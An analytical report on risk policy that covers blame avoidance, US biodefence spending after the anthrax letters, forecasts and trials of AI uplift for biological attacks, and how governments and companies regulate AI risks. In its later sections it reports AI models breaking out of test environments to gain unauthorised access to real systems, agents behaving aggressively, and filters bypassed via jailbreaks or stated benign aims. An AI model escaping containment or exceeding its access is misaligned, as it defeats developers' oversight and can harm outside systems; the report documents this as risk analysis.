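This gives officials a bad incentive. In another of McGraw and colleagues' studies, 111 Princeton students thought terrorists were more likely to attack a building, bridge or station with a truck bomb than with a hijacked aircraft. But they said they would blame the government more for failing to stop the aircraft, rating blame at 3.5 for the aircraft and 2.9 for the truck bomb on a scale from 0 to 6. An official who spent money on preventing the more likely attack would therefore risk more blame if a hijacking happened. McGraw and colleagues suspect that this helps explain heavy spending on aviation security. However, the students may have thought a hijacking less likely because airports had become so well guarded.

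Blame avoidance, meaning the choice of policies that will attract the least criticism if something goes wrong, can look like probability neglect but works differently. Suppose that an official cares only about her own career. An attack that never happens brings her no blame, so she has every reason to ask how likely it is:

expected blame = probability of the attack while she is responsible × blame if it happens

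An official who wants to avoid blame will spend too much on preventing attacks that people find especially upsetting, because she would be blamed heavily for them. But if such an attack became a hundred times less likely, she should lose interest in it, whereas someone who neglects probability would not.

Richard Posner, an American federal judge who wrote a book on catastrophes, described an incentive that works in the opposite direction. He wrote *Panic & predictability* (2006) for The Jerusalem Post after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If a tsunami that kills 250,000 people happens once a century on average, that amounts to 2,500 deaths a year, so a cheap warning system is worth having. But a politician with a limited term will probably have left office before the disaster comes, so neglecting the risk is unlikely to hurt her career.

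*Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) cites an official estimate that New Orleans faced a 0.33 per cent chance each year of the kind of flood that struck in 2005. That comes to almost 10 per cent over thirty years, but only about 1.3 per cent over a four-year political term. A politician who plans to leave after one term could therefore accept the same estimate as a long-term resident and reach the opposite conclusion about paying for better flood defences.

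Posner gives other reasons why officials neglect risks. They have so much to attend to that they ignore risks below some threshold, and countries facing a shared danger may each wait for another to pay. His example was asteroids. NASA was then spending 4 million dollars a year, out of a budget of more than 10 billion, to map large ones passing close to Earth. He also thought that people everywhere tend to dismiss low probabilities, which leaves politicians with little support for costly precautions. This is Sunstein's other kind of probability neglect, in which people treat a small risk as zero.

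In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2016) describes officials who stayed calm about a possible catastrophe. In 2000, a US government laboratory started up a particle collider after one risk model had put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of creating a particle that might eventually destroy the Earth. The laboratory's report called this a comfortable margin of error, though its authors later revised the limit to 1 in 100,000. Johnson points out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone equals more than 700,000 expected deaths. By contrast, the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

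The figure was an upper limit from one model, and the physicists may have had good reason to think the true risk was far lower. Still, even the possible end of the world did not panic these officials. Johnson attributes this kind of judgment partly to agencies' interest in their own projects, and adds that dangers that sound like science fiction are hard to take seriously.

According to Patt and Zeckhauser, international expert groups such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tended not to discuss a possible collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which could raise sea levels by five metres. Their job was to build agreement, and discussing an unlikely catastrophe would have caused controversy.

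Blame avoidance and short terms in office can together lead politicians to neglect a risk before a disaster and rush to act after one. Until a disaster happens, a politician can expect to leave office before the neglect is exposed. Afterwards, another disaster seems more likely, and the public would not forgive a second failure. Kunreuther (2009), in *Commentary on Terrorism and Risk Communication*, observed that people become complacent again as time passes without a repeat.

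### The anthrax letters

American spending on biodefence followed part of this pattern. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Civilian biodefence spending rose from around half a billion dollars in the 2001 financial year (the exact figure depends on what is counted) to several billion the next year. It stayed at that level for more than a decade, and the total passed 60 billion dollars by the early 2010s. In 2004 Congress also set aside 5.6 billion dollars over ten years for Project BioShield, a programme to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons.

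Federal money to fight natural pandemics came in bursts. In November 2005, with a deadly bird flu spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush asked for 7.1 billion dollars to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress provided about 6 billion. It approved more than 7 billion in 2009, after swine flu had arrived. Between emergencies, preparedness declined. Federal preparedness grants to state and local health departments fell from about 940 million dollars in 2002 to under 700 million in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. The national stockpile released about 85 million N95 masks during the swine flu pandemic, and the government had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

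This looks at first like a clear case of money going to guard against a vivid threat instead of a likelier one. Flu pandemics had struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so officials could tell in advance that another pandemic was likely.

But the contrast is smaller than the label "biodefence" suggests. Researchers at the Center for Biosecurity in Baltimore found that the 2013 budget contained about 5.5 billion dollars for civilian biodefence. About nine-tenths of it was for programmes that also served other purposes, such as preparing hospitals and detecting outbreaks. Much of what the government bought because of anthrax could therefore also help against a natural disease.

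If preventing a death is worth 10 million dollars, a round figure close to those that US agencies have used, spending 5.5 billion dollars a year is worthwhile if it prevents 550 expected deaths a year. In one of the official planning scenarios that McGraw and colleagues used, an anthrax release over a large city causes about 13,000 casualties. Even if every casualty died, the spending would be worthwhile only if it cut the annual probability of such an attack by about 4 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect, given that the only fatal biological attack in recent American history had killed five people.

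Covid-19, by contrast, killed more than a million Americans. If a pandemic of that size happens once a century, the expected toll is over 10,000 deaths a year, and the same spending would pay for itself by preventing about one in twenty of them. Counting economic damage would make both targets easier to reach. So the total spending was probably not excessive if it did much to prepare the country for contagious disease, but it is very hard to justify if it mainly protected against anthrax.

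Part of the stockpile's budget clearly went to preparing for too narrow a version of the threat. The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's yearly budget of about half a billion dollars for most of the previous decade. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the vaccine does not protect against flu or coronaviruses. Meanwhile, the government did not replace masks that would have helped in almost any respiratory outbreak.

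The attack may also have misled officials about where the danger came from. In 2010 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. If he did, the letters were evidence of the danger from insiders, and the new laboratories that followed increased the number of people with access to dangerous pathogens.

None of this means that officials had taken the danger of biological attack too seriously overall. An engineered virus that spreads between people could kill far more people than any anthrax attack. *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, from Resources for the Future, reports that when Posner discussed his 2004 book at a Washington research institute, he included a major bioterrorist attack among the disasters that belonged in congressional debate rather than in films. Spending was already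 close to its peak by then.

### Was it probability neglect?

Reasonable caution is one of several possible explanations for the anthrax spending. In the 1990s American officials had learned that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret biological weapons programme, and that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. The letters then showed that someone could prepare deadly spores and would use them. It is sensible to raise an estimate of the risk after such evidence, and a government that has neglected a danger may need to spend a lot at first to catch up.

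Cautious officials would also have changed course as more evidence came in. After the FBI blamed an army scientist, they would have shifted money from vaccine to laboratory security unless they had other reasons to expect a large anthrax attack. Continued heavy purchases of vaccine look less like caution, but they don't establish probability neglect. Vested interests can sustain spending long after anyone is frightened, and in this case the vaccine's maker lobbied to keep its contract and officials who ran established programmes had reasons to defend them.

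The best evidence would come from records of how officials used estimates of likelihood. From 2006 the Department of Homeland Security produced formal assessments of bioterrorism risk that included probabilities for different biological agents. If spending did not follow those probabilities and officials wrote only about how terrible an attack would be, that would support probability neglect. If they wrote about contracts and jobs, agency or commercial interests would be a more likely explanation for the spending.

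Blame avoidance should be stronger in elected officials than in those with secure posts, and stronger for public threats than for secret ones whose handling voters will never hear about. McGraw and colleagues suggest giving some homeland security officials fixed or lifelong appointments, like judges, to free them from political pressure. If these officials made the same choices as elected ones, fear of blame could not be the main reason. There is little evidence from politicians, and it is inconclusive. In the loan experiment by Sheffer and colleagues, some politicians read that an election was a month away and reporters were asking how they would vote. Of this group, 81 per cent supported the extension, compared with 86 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

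An experiment could more directly separate probability neglect from blame avoidance. Researchers would give officials the same description of an attack with different stated probabilities, and tell some of them that the public would learn of their decision. Officials who neglect probability would ask for similar budgets at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, even in private. Those avoiding blame would ask for less at the lower odds, but would give upsetting attacks more weight when the decision was public. McGraw and colleagues did not survey policymakers, and note that officials have formal methods of risk analysis that may restrain their feelings. The experiment would have to test whether officials use those methods when they are frightened.

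## How likely is an AI-assisted biological attack, and how much harm should be expected?

No one is known to have started an epidemic with an AI system's help, so estimates of the risk depend heavily on judgement. The largest survey of expert views is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions), how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent.

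The researchers then described 13 scenarios in which AI systems had gained a new capability by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent for the scenario in which AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Some of the other capabilities raised it by a similar amount. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, but 0.4 per cent if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. First, AI developers would keep their models private and block jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Second, the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

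Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team of virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The researchers thought AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities.

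The experts' figure of 1.5 per cent a year may overstate the current risk, because they were imagining a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected, and they may have assumed that it would have other dangerous abilities as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put nearly the same question to 77 forecasters some months after o3 had passed the test, and the median estimate was again 0.3 per cent. These forecasters may have been counting on safeguards, or doubted that the test had much to do with real attacks.

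The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those chances mean 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Two officials who both weigh the odds carefully could therefore want very different budgets if they rely on different forecasters.

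The 0.3 per cent is also not the chance of an AI-assisted attack, because Parry and colleagues counted both laboratory accidents and deliberate releases as human-caused epidemics. The increase that experts in the first survey attributed to AI, from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, is more relevant to AI policy.

### A trial with beginners

A model that answers virologists' questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group could use the internet but not AI models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched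 off.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use. Three core tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three, compared with four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2 per cent).

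The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. This is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the mid-2025 models, but weak evidence that they had no effect. The models often got important details wrong, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

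Most forecasters had expected AI to help more. Parry and colleagues had asked them to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17), median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30), median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts ranked between the other two groups in accuracy. The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

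Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This change is small given how surprising the results were, but defensible because beginners are only one source of the risk. The forecasters also estimated the chance if a future trial were to find a 25 per cent success rate with AI and 5 per cent without, and their median was 0.7 per cent.

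### Newer models

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems and employs one of the trial's authors. METR accepts that the result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test scores. But it warns that such trials may understate how much AI can help a real attacker, because many participants are slow to learn how to use the models. For example, forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem.

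Newer studies have found larger effects, but only in work on paper or on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a scientific background on written questions and 47 with scientific and programming experience on longer computer tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, though they did worse than the AI models alone. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, 33 biologists with doctorate-level training planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

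Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models, or run one with trained biologists, who could probably make better use of the help. A trial in which beginners question a chatbot also can't measure the risk from AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biological tools, from planning an experiment to carrying it out.

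Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were clearly unable to give meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous biological research. It says it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

### From ability to expected deaths

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the GovAI report, converts this kind of evidence into expected deaths. It covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its author, Luca Righetti, who also worked on the laboratory trial, multiplies a chain of estimates:

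expected deaths a year = people able to make a virus and evade the authorities × chance that each tries that year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Righetti estimates that, without more capable AI, there are about 89,000 such people and a 0.15 per cent chance of an epidemic each year. In his main scenario, AI enables a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make a fairly complex virus, and also helps attackers plan the operation. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.0 per cent. The chance rises less steeply because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates.

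Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At roughly 8 million dollars per death, the additional 12,000 deaths amount to about 100 billion dollars of harm. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower figures. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

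The models of mid-2025 did not reach this scenario. Righetti defines its laboratory half by a randomised trial in which AI raises the success rate of science graduates by 10 percentage points. In the Active Site trial, the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it, but the trial was too small to rule out a 10-point gain. At the upper end of its margin of error, people with AI would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent.

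Other assumptions are even harder to check. Righetti assumes that, with AI available, about 0.06 in every million capable science graduates would attempt an attack each year. Biological terrorism has been so rare that there is little evidence for or against this figure, yet cutting all the attempt rates to a tenth would also cut expected deaths to a tenth. In his main scenario, the 90 per cent range for annual deaths is 1,200 to 305,000.

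Righetti's headline figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulations. Expected harm is the average, which a few very large results pull up. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits his published range only roughly, the average would be between 40,000 and 80,000 deaths a year. An official who accepted all of his assumptions should therefore probably expect more harm than the headline figure suggests.

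### The size of the epidemic

Righetti's headline figures also imply a particular size of epidemic. The annual probability rises by 0.85 percentage points and expected deaths by 12,000, so:

12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths per epidemic

(His table lists 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The midpoints of simulated quantities don't generally multiply together exactly, which may explain the difference.)

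Multiplying the first expert survey's 1.5 per cent by 100,000 deaths gives 1,500 expected deaths a year, an eighth of Righetti's increase, even though the survey's probability is higher. But 100,000 deaths was the minimum size of epidemic the survey asked about, so 1,500 is a minimum too. The table applies three probabilities to three sizes of epidemic.

| Annual probability | 100,000 deaths | 1.4 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
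|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (survey median) | 300 | 4,200 | 30,000 |
| 0.85% (increase in the GovAI model) | 850 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| 1.5% (survey median, given certain AI capabilities) | 1,500 | 21,000 | 150,000 |

Expected deaths vary fivefold across these probabilities and a hundredfold across the epidemic sizes. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how steeply the probability of an epidemic falls with its size, and there is almost no evidence on that for engineered diseases.

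Suppose that every epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people, and that one ten times as deadly is ten times less likely. If the worst would kill all 8 billion people, the average toll is about 1.2 million, close to the figure implied by Righetti's model. Only 1 per cent of these epidemics would kill more than 10 million people, but they would account for over 60 per cent of the expected deaths. If an epidemic ten times as deadly is instead a hundred times less likely, the average toll drops to 200,000. With a 1.5 per cent chance of an epidemic each year, the first assumption gives about 18,000 expected deaths a year and the second gives 3,000.

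Someone who pictures the worst case may therefore be thinking about the part of the risk that contributes most to expected loss. Picturing the worst case is a mistake only if they treat it as typical or forget how improbable it is.

Countries officially reported about 7 million deaths from Covid-19. One such pandemic a century would average 70,000 deaths a year, nearly six times Righetti's 12,000. On these numbers, Mauroni's complaint that a natural pandemic is the more probable danger is fair, but a risk one-sixth as large still deserves substantial effort.

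### The September 2026 disclosures

The surveys and models contain little direct evidence about who is trying to misuse AI for biology. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases from its own platform and said that, to its knowledge, no private company had done this before. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published two days earlier, covered hostile uses of AI more generally, including misuse of Google's Gemini models.

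The people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, most with links to state-supported research. They used its Claude models, directly or through resellers, from places where Anthropic doesn't offer them. Some wanted help with grant applications, others with planning or analysis. All of the research could have served medicine as well as weapons. In one case, Anthropic's filters limited a scientist to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. In three others, the filters largely didn't hinder the work because it fell outside what they are meant to block.

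Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. It reviewed 30 days of use linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Others who reported the story dropped some of this caution. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report before publication and found the cases "chilling". Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), an article by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, presents the cases as proof that some people are already trying to do harm with AI. It describes one project as an effort to make toxins more harmful, although Anthropic says the stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines.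 A critic of alarmism could fairly cite this as an example of people interpreting an ambiguous finding in the worst way because the subject is frightening.

Anthropic's motives are mixed. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for vigilance might help the sale. But Anthropic is frank about failures in its report, including one case in which the operators of a banned service were back within days.

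The disclosures should not change Righetti's estimate much, because he modelled lone attackers, whereas they describe trained scientists backed by institutions. The disclosures fit better with Hersman and Nelson's complaint that state programmes get too little attention. Estimating the expected loss from such programmes would require knowing how likely the research is to lead to a weapon or a serious accident, and how much AI adds to that likelihood. Anthropic did not estimate either.

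### Obstacles and defences

Jetelina argues that AI mostly supplies knowledge, while making a dangerous pathogen also takes physical laboratory work. The difficulties beginners had in the Active Site trial support her argument. She also points to a biological trade-off, in which viruses tend to be highly lethal or highly contagious but seldom both. This is a better reason to doubt the most extreme outcomes than to doubt the risk as a whole, since Covid-19 killed only a small share of the people it infected and still killed millions. If the trade-off is hard to overcome, very large death tolls become less likely relative to moderate ones, which would bring the average closer to the survey's floor.

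AI can also strengthen defences. As Portside notes, it could speed up the development of vaccines and treatments for a new virus. In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a programme to help governments and researchers prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). A faster vaccine would reduce deaths from an attack and also from the natural pandemics that critics consider more likely.

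The first survey can be used to estimate what safeguards are worth. In the scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, safeguards cut the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. This drop of 0.85 percentage points happens to equal the increase in Righetti's model. It would prevent 850 expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and about 12,000 if each killed 1.4 million. At 8 million dollars per death, the safeguards would be worth roughly 7 billion dollars a year in the first case and 100 billion in the second.

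These values assume that AI has reached the capability in the scenario and that the median expert is right about the odds. If the whole risk were instead 0.005 per cent, as the more sceptical forecasters in the later survey estimated, eliminating it would save five expected lives a year at the lower death toll, which would justify spending about 40 million dollars.

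## What have governments and companies done about AI-assisted biological attack, compared with other AI risks?

Most of the measures aimed specifically at AI-assisted biological attack have come from AI companies. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which its policy reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule it out through testing. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

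The protections include training models to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs called classifiers that scan conversations and block some of them, and tightening security against theft of the model. Anthropic's most recent models still restrict biological queries that people could misuse, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

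Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that classifiers made up close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of the company's models. Classifiers can also block legitimate questions, such as those from a vaccine researcher.

The filters miss some dangerous work too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* cites one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which Claude gave a user information because the stated aim was to weaken a pathogen. The article also says Google reported a single user who tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon.

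All of this is company policy, which companies can loosen as well as tighten. OpenAI's most recent change was towards more caution. It rewrote its safety rules and added monitoring after an incident in which its AI agents behaved aggressively, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026).

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order synthetic DNA. Many companies that sell it have voluntarily screened customers and orders since 2009, long before chatbots could discuss virology. Screening guards against attackers whether or not they use AI, so not all of its cost should be counted as spending on AI risk. That cost is probably modest, since non-profit groups supply free screening software.

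In April 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework under which researchers with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from companies that screen orders. The National Institutes of Health followed with its own purchasing rules in October. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes these as an attempt to formalise and extend screening. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. Even before the order, the framework did not require companies to screen sales to private buyers.

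The delay is evidence against the idea that fear of an engineered plague dominates policy. Screening was one of two measures that experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought would together remove most of the added risk from AI. It is also cheap, and the government had already written the rules.

### Government testing

Britain and the United States both announced institutes to test advanced AI models in November 2023. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had around 66 million pounds a year in 2025. Congress allowed up to 10 million dollars for the American one in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both institutes study biological misuse alongside cyberattacks and other dangers, so only part of either sum is for biology.

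In June 2026 the White House also set up a voluntary system of model reviews, which can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The system is not entirely voluntary in practice, since Anthropic had to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that month on the Commerce Department's orders. A restricted version of Mythos, with extra protections, became available again later. Scribner, who reports both steps, doesn't say which danger prompted the order, so the order can't be counted as a measure against biological attack.

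Testing has struggled to keep up with the technology. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a meeting of more than 50 specialists, one of whom said that policy discussions that year relied on research published in 2024 about models built in 2022. Participants also complained that responsibility for AI and biology was scattered across agencies and that the subject lacked advocates. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, paid for the meeting, so the participants may have been inclined to want more action. Even so, they warned against overconfidence in both directions, because an impressive answer from a model may not lead to anything in a laboratory, and the practical obstacles that protect people today may not last.

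### Laws on catastrophic risk

California was the first US state to pass a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set a safety standard or let officials block a model.

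A catastrophe under this law is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than 1 billion dollars of damage. The model must have contributed to it in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In this respect the law treats biology more strictly than cyberattack, since it covers a terrorist who gets expert help from a chatbot to make a virus but not a criminal who uses one to shut down a power grid.

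New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but takes effect only in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. An accompanying code of practice names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

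| Measure | Dates | Legal force | Other AI risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological safeguards | Since May and July 2025 | Company policy | Both companies have separate rules for other risks |
| US framework for DNA screening | Issued April 2024, sent back for revision May 2025 | Condition of federal research money | None |
| California's law | In force since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million | Loss of control; crimes by unsupervised AI |
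| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Fines of up to $3 million | Much the same as California's |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation |
| US federal model review | Since June 2026 | Voluntary | General |

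The framework for DNA screening is the only government measure in the table aimed at biology alone, and it is also the one the government sent back for revision. The laws cover biology along with other dangers. A company that writes a risk plan for California has to address loss of control, regardless of any concern about biological attack.

### Other AI risks

Cyberattack has attracted at least as much effort as biology. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access, and up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use, to selected organisations that maintain important programs. By comparison, OpenAI led a 15-million-dollar investment in Red Queen Bio, a biodefence company, in November 2025. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports an AI safety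 expert's warning that a "'Mythos' moment" is still to come in biology. Governments also have much larger budgets for computer security in general. The White House asked for about 13 billion dollars for the civilian agencies' cybersecurity in 2025, though most of that has little to do with AI.

The companies have interrupted their work because of loss of control. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Scribner reports that they also slowed development for a time. Such a pause can hurt a company more than a filter, because its competitors carry on. Public funding for research on loss of control is small. The British institute launched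 a £15 million fund for it in July 2025.

Governments deal with fraud mostly through rules that apply whether or not the fraudster used AI. Since October 2024, for example, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer scams, up to 85,000 pounds. One rule that does target AI is a February 2024 ruling by the US communications regulator that automated calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent.

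Governments have made very few rules about job losses from AI. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, which gathers information but does not protect anyone's income. Governments spend far more on unemployment insurance and retraining, which do protect incomes, than on any measure against biological attack, but these programs predate the current worry about AI.

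The main tool against concentration of power is competition law. An American judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. The order could limit Google's advantage over other AI companies, but it does not address the risk that a few AI companies together, or a government that controls their systems, become too powerful.

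Judged by AI-specific rules alone, biology, cyberattack and loss of control therefore appear to receive plenty of attention, and jobs and power almost none. This is partly because such a count leaves out older programmes that also apply to harms from AI. A worker who loses a job to AI can claim the same benefits as any other unemployed worker, but no older programme stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a virus.

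### How experts rank the risks

Judging whether biology gets more than its share requires an estimate of what that share should be. The broadest available comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts cited in the first section for its estimate of 12 per cent. In late 2025, the experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, answering anonymously over several rounds, and could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons.

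The experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no additional measures. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies instead, their estimates fell for every risk, but none fell below 5 per cent.

| Risk | No additional measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
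| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts put environmental harm at 12 per cent and inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent even with practical measures. On these numbers, weapons and cyberattacks belong near the top of the list, but concentration of power and unemployment, which the catastrophic-risk laws barely address, come close behind.

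The survey also asked every expert to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 per cent, followed by concentration of power, chosen by 24 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks also ranked near the top in estimated severity, whereas one might expect a much lower severity ranking if vivid scenarios had inflated the experts' worry. Overreliance on AI, a much less dramatic danger, did show a gap, ranking eighth among the worries but 20th in estimated severity. These results are only mildly reassuring, because a frightening image could have raised the severity estimates as well.

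The survey gives no separate figure for biology. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malicious software and autonomous weapons as well as engineered diseases, and "dangerous capabilities" overlaps with it. The biological forecasts in the previous section can suggest how much of the 21 per cent might come from epidemics. If the annual chance is 1.5 per cent, the chance of at least one such epidemic in five years is:

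1 − (1 − 0.015)^5 ≈ 7.3%

At 0.3 per cent a year, the total is about 1.5 per cent. Biology might then account for between a fourteenth and a third of the 21 per cent. Neither fraction is reliable, because different people answered the two surveys and the biological figures include laboratory accidents.

The definitions differ too. The biological forecasts used a threshold of 100,000 deaths. The Delphi study used a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others, since a single very destructive hurricane can cost 100 billion dollars. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would probably qualify through its economic damage alone. The Delphi study acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever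 harm was easiest to measure.

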